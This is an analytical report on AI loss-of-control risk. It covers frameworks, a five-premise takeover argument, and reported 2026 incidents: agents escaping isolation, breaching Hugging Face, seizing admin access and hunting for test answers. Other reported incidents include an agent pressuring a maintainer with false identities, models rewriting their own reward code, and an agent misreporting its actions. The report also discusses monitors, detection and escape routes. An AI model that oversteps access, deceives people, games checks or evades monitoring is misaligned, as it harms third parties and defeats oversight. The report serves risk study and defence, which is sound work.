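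If Bostrom is right, the tools a system starts with are a poor guide to what it will eventually be able to do. Taking away a robot arm or an internet connection might only delay a sufficiently capable system. Safeguards would have to focus on how capable developers make a system and what goals it acquires, and to begin before deployment, since the people who test a system may already be its gatekeepers. *The AI risk repository* records a starker scenario, in which dangerous capabilities alone are enough for loss of control. Bostrom also makes the threat depend on the system's goals.

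*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, provides terms that fit Bostrom's claim into the three-part scheme. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it could obtain from its present position. In one of the paper's examples, a model cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web. Addition is still a reachable capability for it, because it can find an online calculator. Bostrom's superintelligence has very limited contextual capabilities but enormous reachable ones.

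The main objection is that intelligence is not the same as power. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), separates the two and argues that people and organizations will keep most of the control even when AI is advanced. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a system can affect the world only through some channel, such as a software tool, an office procedure or a person who acts on its output. Cognitive ability does not automatically bring money or political authority. Restricting the channels can therefore limit the harm from a failure without changing the model.

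Sienicki and Sienicki qualify this in ways that concede much to Bostrom. Someone must be able to enforce the restriction, and its value depends on whether the system can get around it through people or connected systems. A text interface makes this possible whenever the reader can be persuaded. They add that access can change, so the limits at the start of a deployment are incomplete evidence of the limits later.

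There is still dispute over how capable a system must be before it can widen its own access. Bostrom thought it would have to be very advanced, but the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed suggest that the early steps take much less than superintelligence. Entering a network still gives a system far less power than the command of people and machinery that Bostrom described.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives a practical reason to restrict opportunity. Researchers do not agree on which capabilities lead to loss of control, or at what level, but a company can decide today whether an agent needs an email account. The *Playbook* distinguishes an agent's affordances from its permissions, which are the actions it is authorized to take. For example, an agent may be able to open a social media site but have permission only to read it.

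The *Playbook* expects such limits to weaken in the longer term. Advanced systems may manipulate people into granting more access, and companies and governments will have reasons to grant it anyway, because an agent with wide access is more useful. The second pressure is probably stronger, at least for systems well short of superintelligence, because it doesn't require the system to escape.

An operator who hands over the controls for convenience gives an agent what Bostrom's system had to talk its way into.

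### Multiplying the three factors

One way to combine inclination, opportunity and ability is to multiply their probabilities:

P(harm) = P(inclined) × P(access given inclined) × P(success given both)

"Inclined" means that the system tends towards a particular harm. "Access" means that it has the affordances it needs to cause that harm, and "success" means that it then does so, which depends largely on its capabilities. The equation is exact for harm that requires all three, but its values are hard to estimate.

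In an invented example, companies deploy 10,000 agents, and 200 of them (2%) have a harmful inclination. Half of those 200 have the access they need, and 30% of those with access succeed, so 30 agents cause harm, or 0.3% of the total. If inclined agents can gain access themselves, perhaps by asking for it or finding a stored password, so that 90% of them have it, then 180 have access. At the same success rate, 54 cause harm, or 0.54% of the total.

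An analyst could easily miss the difference, because the obvious way to estimate access is to count how many deployed agents have it. If the rate stays at 50% among the 9,800 agents without the inclination, then 4,900 of them have access, and the 180 inclined agents with access bring the total to 5,080, or 50.8% of all deployed agents. An analyst who rounds that to 50% and puts it into the formula gets 0.3% again and underestimates the risk by 44%. The correct input is the rate of access among inclined agents, which nobody can measure without knowing which agents are inclined.

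The dependence can also run the other way, as when a company's tests catch most of the inclined agents and it withdraws their access.

| Invented case | Inclined | Access given inclined | Success given both | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclination makes no difference to access | 2% | 50% | 30% | 0.3% |
| Inclined agents widen their own access | 2% | 90% | 30% | 0.54% |
| They also wait for a favourable moment | 2% | 90% | 60% | 1.08% |
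| Tests catch most of them and the company withdraws access | 2% | 10% | 30% | 0.06% |

Terrorism analysts ran into the same problem with a similar formula. Cox objected in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008) that multiplying the three terms ignores correlations among them. Brown and Cox showed in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that the chance of success given an attack depends on the attacker's rule for deciding when to strike. An attacker who waits until success is nearly certain succeeds more often than an impatient one but takes longer to act. An analyst who doesn't know the rule therefore cannot estimate the chance of success. Inclination may also affect ability. *AI Systems of Concern* (2023) describes power-seeking behaviour as always driving a system to increase its own capabilities.

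Ignoring these links can lead a defender to choose the wrong safeguard. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker with two plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance, either of which would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000. Guarding against B alone looks best because B is more likely to succeed. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, guarding against B alone saves an expected 540,000 lives, while guarding against both saves 576,000. An agent that can probe several routes to its goal presents a similar problem, unlike one that acts haphazardly with whatever access it has.

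Sienicki and Sienicki object to multiplying for a different reason. If any factor is zero, the whole result is zero. A model without tools would score zero for access, although a user might still follow its dangerous advice. A model without harmful inclinations would score zero even if a criminal were using it. They therefore write separate expressions for misalignment, misuse, organizational failure and competition, and assign no weights to the factors in any of them. The product above covers only harm from a system that is itself inclined to cause it, so a low result does not show that the risk of misuse is low.

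### Tool use and unreliability

The Commission classes skill at using tools as a capability and access to them as an affordance, the same split it makes for embodiment. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) instead divides capabilities into inherent ones and extrinsic ones gained through external tools, so adding a plug-in adds a capability. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) treats an agent's components and design as affordances, and executing code or altering permissions as capabilities. It favours analysing capabilities over specific tools, since a single connector to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, allows an agent to do several different things.

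Changing the model and its tools separately settles most cases. Ability matters if a better model with the same tools produces a different result, and opportunity matters if the same model with different tools does. Often both matter, as with the online calculator. Altering permissions is harder to classify because it is an ability that creates opportunities. An agent with this ability can change its own affordances during deployment, which is how 50% could become 90% in the worked example.

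Unreliability is harder to classify. The Commission lists "lack of performance reliability" as a propensity, which is odd if a propensity is what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". On that account, an unreliable model lacks the capability. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* classes such failures as "inadequacy", but notes that the boundary between capability and inadequacy can blur. For example, a model that generates falsehoods may be capable of writing fiction or inadequate at telling the truth.

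Prompting a model to do better can help distinguish a tendency from an inability. If it invents legal citations but stops once a user asks it to check each one, it had the ability but tended not to use it. If it keeps inventing them, it probably lacks the ability. A developer can try to correct a tendency by changing what training rewards, but correcting an inability means making the model more capable, which may increase other risks. The test can fail when a model detects an evaluation and underperforms, which the Commission's definition of deception includes, because this can look exactly like inability to the evaluator.

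### Sorting the water company's agent

| Group | Water-company case |
|---|---|
| Capability | The agent could restart a pump and silence an alarm, but could not repair the fault |
| Propensity | It tended to get tickets closed by whatever means worked |
| Affordance | Its login covered alarms as well as pumps, and nobody supervised it at night |

Silencing the alarm belongs under propensity because leaving the ticket open would have taken no skill. The failure to repair the pump is an inability, and the Code's list of capabilities has no entry for inabilities. The closest entry is lack of reliability, which the Code lists as a propensity.

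The company could most easily have changed the affordance. *The Loss of Control Playbook* advises operators to consider every action that a new affordance would allow and to limit permissions to the minimum the task requires. Restarting a stalled pump does not require control of its alarm, so a narrower login would have blocked what the agent did that night, but it would not have changed what training had rewarded. If the ticket system also let the agent record the alarm as a sensor fault, the agent might have closed the ticket that way, and the technician would still have found a closed ticket and a pump under pressure.

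## Access to networks and technology

Restricting an AI agent's login protects a water company only while the agent cannot gain wider access. In many accounts of severe AI risk, a system starts with little more than a network connection, which it could use to obtain money, computers, user accounts and skilled help.

### The argument in five premises

Sotala (2010), in *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening*, made an early argument that an AI system, unlike a person, could be in many places at once by running copies of itself. It could buy the hardware or hijack other people's computers, as criminals do to build botnets. Sotala therefore compared such a system to a society of closely coordinated agents rather than a lone genius.

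Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also describes how an AI system could act in the physical world. In one scenario, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a system orders custom-made molecules from commercial laboratories, then uses payment or deception to get someone to combine them.

The full argument has five premises:

1. The system has a connection to the outside world or gets one.
2. Through it, the system obtains money, accounts and computing power, and keeps running where its operator cannot stop it.
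3. It gets into important systems, such as company networks or the equipment that runs infrastructure.
4. It does this before anyone notices, or faster than anyone can respond.
5. It turns its control of computers into serious harm to people.

Whether a system would be inclined to do any of this depends on the dispositions it acquires in training.

Each extra premise makes the whole argument less likely to hold, but there may be several ways to satisfy each one. Sotala stressed this in later work on what he called disjunctive scenarios, in which any one of several paths is enough for a catastrophe. In an invented example, a system must complete four steps and has one route through each, which works 20% of the time. Its chance of completing all four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. With three independent routes through each step, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and the chance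 of completing all four steps is about 5.7%, roughly 35 times as high. This increase depends on the routes being independent. If the same monitor covers all three routes through a step, they may all fail together, and the extra two add very little.

### Granted, taken and handed over

An operator grants access by giving a system a tool or connection for its work. A system takes access when it gets past a limit the operator set. A person hands over access when they give the system something of their own during the work, such as a password or an approval, because the system asked for it or because it saves trouble. Whoever configures the system can prevent the first, whoever secures its surroundings can prevent the second, and anyone the system deals with can prevent the third.

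In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran AI agents on a hacking exercise in a simulated network. Staff had deliberately connected the agents to the internet to let them download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions by the agents against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

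In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get a person to hand over access. It tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, and no agent tried to break out of the test environment. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because that had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its actions affected the real world. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so the rate of 9 runs in 43 is a poor guide to how often such actions would occur elsewhere.

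AISI later looked for the same behaviour in simulations and found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attempts more often than earlier OpenAI models to tamper with software that others would install.

Anthropic's own incidents combined access that the company granted by mistake with access that its models took. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the models gained unauthorised access to systems during tests in which they accidentally had an internet connection. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that the targets of Claude's unintended actions included some US government websites.

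OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents gained network access that the company had tried to deny them. OpenAI had set up training and tests so that many of its agents would be offline and isolated from one another, but by late May some had reached the internet and were leaving each other notes on a message board. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the system the agents were using, without understanding what they had been doing with it, and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had restored both their internet access and the message board. On 11 and 12 July they got into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained some private data. They then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to a research cluster.

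The agents were looking for answers to a hacking test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted, so the break-in did not improve their scores. Some agents declined to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

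NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Agents also overreach in smaller ways during ordinary office use. OpenAI describes a model that noticed a missing resource, explored other machines of the employee it was working for, and then tried to reach colleagues' machines without a good reason. The attempt failed, and OpenAI rated the incident low severity.

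### Loss of control as an unauthorised effect

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of loss of control that a computer can apply. An agent's action counts if the operator had not authorised it, it changed something that an outside observer could check, and no safeguard stopped the change. Only considering a forbidden action does not count.

Researchers tested five models on simulated jobs such as sorting email and managing a software release. In every run, the agent had a legitimate task and a permitted way to proceed. The researchers varied whether the agent was under time or performance pressure, whether it could still see its operator's limits, and whether a forbidden action was available. Hiding the limits imitates what can happen in long tasks, when software saves space by replacing an agent's full history with a summary that may keep the goal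 but omit a prohibition.

The first study had 1,200 runs over six kinds of job. These are the rates of loss of control, with 300 runs behind each figure:

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can see its limits | 0% | 9.33% |
| Summary has dropped the limits | 0% | 55% |

The zeros in the first column are almost guaranteed by definition, since an agent cannot carry out a forbidden action that is unavailable to it. The second column is more informative. Removing the limits raised the rate by almost 46 percentage points, whereas pressure raised the overall rate only from 14.5% to 17.7%.

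Ying and colleagues tested models on ten further kinds of job, applying pressure, dropping the limits and making a forbidden action available. The models took that action in 62% of runs, ranging from 30% for the most careful model to 92% for the least careful. When they restored the limits and changed nothing else, the rate fell to zero in 250 runs. On four of those jobs, the rate was also zero with a summary that kept the limits, compared with 87% with a summary that left them out.

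Keeping prohibitions in the summary is therefore an easy and apparently very effective safeguard. It may be incomplete, because in 28 of the 300 runs in the first study's upper right cell, the agent crossed a limit it could see. The experiment also gave each agent the forbidden action as a ready-made tool, so it measures how agents use access they already have and provides little evidence about whether they could obtain more.

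The definition has the advantage that nobody has to judge what an agent intended. A second AI model, which did not know the official result, agreed with it in 94.5% of the runs in the first study and in all of the later ones. But the definition leaves out a good deal:

- Blocked attempts. The model that tried to reach colleagues' machines at OpenAI would not count, although its failure depended on the security of those machines.
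- Authorised harm. If the water company had authorised its agent to silence alarms, the technician's broken arm would involve no loss of control.
- Recovery. An agent that sends one unauthorised refund and then stops when told to counts, even though its operator can still correct it and shut it down.
- Severity. Deleting three emails counts the same as taking down a production system.

Applying the definition also requires a clear list of what the operator has authorised. AISI had given its agents no rule about contacting outsiders, so an analyst would have to infer one before applying the definition to them.

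Safety tests often check whether a model refuses harmful requests. Ying and colleagues note that these tests miss the failure they studied, because nobody in their experiment asks for anything harmful. What an agent writes can also be a poor guide to what it does next. In one run, an agent reported that it was holding back a software release, then published it on the next turn. During the July incident, one of OpenAI's agents wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but went ahead after another agent posted a message approving it. A tester who scored only the text would have wrongly recorded that both agents held back.

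The setting also affects behaviour. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

### Breaking into a defended network

Until recently, sceptics could object to the third premise that AI systems had broken into only weakly defended networks, along routes that testers had planted. AISI built a harder simulated company network, called Zero Energy, with no planted route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a US security company helped to build it and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its design. The models started on a machine attached to the network, without a login, and had to gain administrative control of the part used for research. Mathur's *OpenAI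 GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months on the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The fastest run cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve attempts is a small sample, and at 95% confidence the true success rate could be as low as about 78%. A rate of 78% rather than 100% would make little difference to an attacker who can try again for $168.

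The test conditions limit what this result shows. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off their internet access. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The machines ran automated protection, but no security team monitored them or responded to alerts. Some standard Windows protections were off, and the software lacked recent updates. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. An official at the National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

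Other conditions probably also led AISI to understate what the models can do. Help Net Security notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve the results. Budget limits also affected earlier measurements. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of 8 months the previous November. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes that AISI limited each model to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, for this estimate. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many.

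The security company Irregular had tested GPT-6 Astra in September. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%. It also reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This last result is hard to compare with AISI's for the same model, since the two testers may mean different things by "hardened". AISI's network had strong preventive security but no active defenders, and most organisations that worry about sophisticated attackers pay for both.

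OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical", its highest rating, if the model can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out this rating for Astra.

### Money, computers and copies

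An AI system that breaks into a network may still lack a secure place to run. AISI published RepliBench in 2025 to test whether models could copy themselves and survive without their operators. It covers four skills: obtaining money and computing power, getting a copy of the model's parameters out, starting the copy on another machine, and keeping it running. The best of the five models first tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The models did worse at passing service providers' identity checks and at keeping a copy running for long. Those scores are now old, and they are weak evidence of what models that can solve Zero Energy could do.

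Hardware is a more lasting obstacle. Sotala conceded that running many copies would depend on how much computing power each needed and on the bandwidth between them. He cited estimates of botnet size ranging from a few thousand machines to 350,000. Even a botnet of the larger size would be poorly suited to running the largest models, which need fast memory and closely linked processors that scattered home computers lack. A system would probably have to rent or break into a data centre, where the owner would have reason to notice an unexplained load.

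The July incident suggests that a system may not need its own computers to do damage. OpenAI's agents pooled the computing power of separate test runs, on machines OpenAI was paying for. This gave them a great deal of capacity but left them dependent on a company that could turn the machines off. OpenAI's account does not describe any agent moving its own parameters to an outside machine. These incidents still provide no real example of the second half of premise 2, that a system keeps running beyond its operator's reach.

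A person can carry out that step for models with published parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can already run a copy, and the developer cannot recall it. AISI found in July 2026 that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed as well on hacking tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would also match the most recent jumps in ability.

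### Detection and human defenders

Premise 4 is where human defenders have the best case. Their record in 2026 is mixed, but it improved quickly.

| Incident | Activity began | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 19 July |
| AISI's agents on the open internet | 25 July | 28 July |
| OpenAI model online during training | 20 September | Within 15 minutes |

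Hugging Face caught and contained the attack before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. This supports the defenders' side, since Hugging Face had no access to the agents' reasoning and no warning from their developer. AISI stopped its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert. But AISI also wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

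OpenAI did worst at acting on what its own staff had seen. A team had noticed the message board and the internet access in late May, but the people who handled the problem in early July did not know how significant these findings were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. Outside investigators cannot fully check this because, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

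OpenAI has since replayed the July activity with its new monitors, which examine models' internal activity, written reasoning and use of tools. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A replay is an easy test, since the designers knew what they were looking for. The September incident was a fairer test, and monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began to review the alert three minutes later.

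An alert helps only if someone can act on it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed during the September escape.

Evasion test results also favour defenders so far. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, while its scores for breaking in rose to 100%. If that pattern continues, spending on monitoring networks may do more good than spending on making them harder to enter. Zero Energy could not test evasion because it had no defenders to evade.

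### From computers to physical harm

Control of computers is enough to hurt people, without a laboratory or other machinery. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack shut down some online services for days at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Premise 5 is easiest to accept for this kind of harm. It is serious for people who rely on a payment, but staff can eventually repair it.

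The evidence for greater harm is thinner. In the attack on the Monterrey water utility, attackers using AI got into the office computers but failed to reach the industrial controls. An attacker who does reach such controls must also understand the equipment, and operators can often notice a pump behaving oddly and work it by hand. Laboratory work adds further delays. Sotala imagined a system that could do twenty-five years' worth of thinking in about eight seconds. It would still have to wait for deliveries or for cells to grow, and wait again if an experiment failed. Each order also gives a supplier a chance to ask who wants the material and why.

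These bottlenecks limit how fast a system could act more than what it could eventually do. A system could wait if nobody found it in the meantime, so premise 5 depends heavily on premise 4. The bottlenecks also weaken as people connect more laboratories and equipment to networks.

### Cutting the connection

Developers can most easily intervene at premise 1. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on its latest models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold after that. On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep offline. It contacted another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.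 After discovering this, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out a new policy of training frontier models without live internet access. The agents practice browsing on a stored copy of web material, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI also has its own models attack the barriers. They found weaknesses in almost every remaining service that connected the training systems to the outside, and the company says it has since fixed these and tightened its network restrictions. The result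 gives more confidence in the testing than in the barriers, because the services had already been through a round of hardening after July. OpenAI concludes that it should not rely on isolation alone.

A sealed environment may also leak information to the agent inside it, even when it blocks the agent's actions. When AISI ran an open-source agent in such an environment in April, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite countermeasures.

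The offline policy covers training, but customers buy agents to use online. OpenAI's Dots, for example, browse the web and operate apps for users, who have to give them the access that the company withheld during training. OpenAI accepts that isolation protects less once agents are in use, and that safety depends more on monitoring and on how the model tends to behave.

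## Harmful dispositions learned from data and training

Once a company connects an agent to the internet, the risk of harm depends heavily on what the model tends to do there. Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, most of it from the web. In post-training, the developer uses example answers and rewards to turn it into a useful assistant. A developer or customer may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The model can acquire a harmful disposition at any of these points, in at least five ways.

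| Origin | How the disposition arises | Who can most easily prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The model reproduces patterns in its training text, including stories about hostile AI | The developer who selects the text |
| Gaming the score | A flawed check gives high scores to work that only looks right | Whoever writes the check |
| Narrow training that spreads | Bad examples on one subject change the model's conduct on others | Whoever fine-tunes the model |
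| Sabotage | Someone plants harmful examples in the data | Whoever vets the data |
| Transmission | The model trains on another AI system's output, or copies it while working | Whoever supplies that output |

### Imitation of text about AI

When a developer tells a language model that it is an AI assistant, the model predicts what such an assistant would do, partly from descriptions of AI in its training text. Much of the text about AI, in fiction and in safety research, describes systems that deceive people or rebel. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes models behave worse, an effect they call self-fulfilling misalignment.

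Researchers trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One of these models got documents that showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other got documents that showed them behaving well. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which would help an AI system deceive people, gain power or avoid shutdown. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

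These are the rates at which the models chose the bad action:

| Training text | Scenarios that the invented documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text was close to indifferent rather than hostile. Adding stories of bad AI made little difference, and none in scenarios the stories did not cover. After post-training, the model trained on those stories behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Stories of good AI had a much larger and lasting effect. After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on stories of good AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary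 text.

The experiment is good evidence that text about AI shapes a model's choices, but weaker evidence that hostile stories make models hostile. The filter removed neutral as well as hostile discussion of AI, so the improvement from 45% to 31% may not come from removing the hostile text. The models were also small, and they picked from two written options instead of acting. For developers, the useful finding is that adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones and lowered scores on tests of general ability by at most four percentage points.

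### Rewards for gaming the score

Reinforcement learning with flawed scoring can teach a model to exploit the flaw, a behaviour known as reward hacking. For example, a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers may score as well as one that works. The water company's agent had learned a form of reward hacking. NIST notes that developers began to encounter this problem as they relied more on reinforcement learning for complex work such as software development.

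Models that learn to exploit flaws in their training tasks can go on to cheat in ways the developer never rewarded. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit. Some of the models then rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, without being trained to. They did this less than 1% of the time in new settings, but neither retraining them to stop the simpler cheating nor training them to be harmless eliminated it.

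*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports much higher rates after fine-tuning on examples of cheating instead of training with rewards. After fine-tuning on cases where cheating did minor harm, a model successfully cheated on 78% of tasks where cheating did serious harm, up from 28%. When it was trained only on tasks without oversight, its rate of successful cheating on tasks that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the model didn't have to generalise very far.

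In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI report that harmful behavior spread less widely from real coding tasks. Models that learned to game these tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

Researchers disagree about whether models know that they are cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that they do, because the models METR tested showed awareness that users did not want this behaviour and disavowed it when asked. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from AISI, found cheating in all of AISI's capability tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. According to CyberScoop, fewer than half of the models in AISI's study called the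 rule-breaking wrong when a user challenged them.

METR's cases would be misalignment under DeepMind's definitions, because the system knows it is acting against what its developer wants. Some of AISI's cases could be mistakes. But a model's answers when questioned are weak evidence either way, because post-training also shapes how a model describes its own conduct.

### Narrow training that spreads

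Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues produced it by training models on bad advice. In each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions and wrote correct and incorrect answers. Models trained on the incorrect answers gave misaligned answers far outside the subject, while those trained on the correct ones did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

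In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) measured emergent misalignment in four models with public parameters. Each model was trained on 5,400 examples of medical, legal or security advice and then answered eight open-ended questions 30 times. Models trained on subtly harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.42% for models trained on good advice in the same subjects.

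A likely explanation is that the model learns to act as a bad character rather than learning a set of bad facts. Both teams used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many patterns, some of which match ideas people can name. Wang and colleagues found one they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter and colleagues strengthened a pattern in one model and got misaligned answers 62% of the time, well above any rate they got from fine-tuning. The written reasoning of some OpenAI models also included mentions of a "bad boy" persona.

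Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Because a reward carries much less information than thousands of written answers, they think this result suggests that the bad character was already in the model and training only had to bring it out.

To find where the harmful character comes from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the model's harmful patterns. They found many stories about villains and domination, which suggests that the model learns the character by imitating such text and that narrow training then selects it. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably produce misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model wrote from the same content did, so the form of the examples matters as well as their subject.

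The effect can be strong in larger models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% in Llama-3.3-70B. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered the rate only to 21–24%.

This misalignment is also easier to prevent or undo than those figures suggest. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 200 good examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of each model's fine-tuning data was ordinary conversation, and only one of six models became significantly misaligned, at 18%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment varies from question to question and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts where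 it will appear. A company therefore has a fair chance of avoiding the problem if it mixes its data and tests the fine-tuned model on unrelated subjects, but it could miss the problem if it checks only whether a medical model gives good medical advice.

### Sabotaged training data

A saboteur has to get harmful examples past whoever checks the data. The harmful advice that Vetter and colleagues used had already been filtered by its makers to remove openly harmful answers and anything that safety classifiers flagged as dangerous, but what remained still made the models misaligned. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong answers, which are harder for a checker to catch, did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones.

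These models, however, were trained only on bad answers, whereas most saboteurs could corrupt only part of a company's data. Wang and colleagues found that the degree of misalignment depended on the share of incorrect answers, and in *Activation Oracles*, mixing in ordinary conversation prevented most of the misalignment. None of these experiments involved a saboteur, so they show what bad data can do once it is in the training set, but not how easily someone could put it there.

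Dilution may offer less protection against a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. Testers who never use the cue will see normal behaviour. An experiment with lists of numbers shows how specific such a cue can be.

### Transmission from other AI systems

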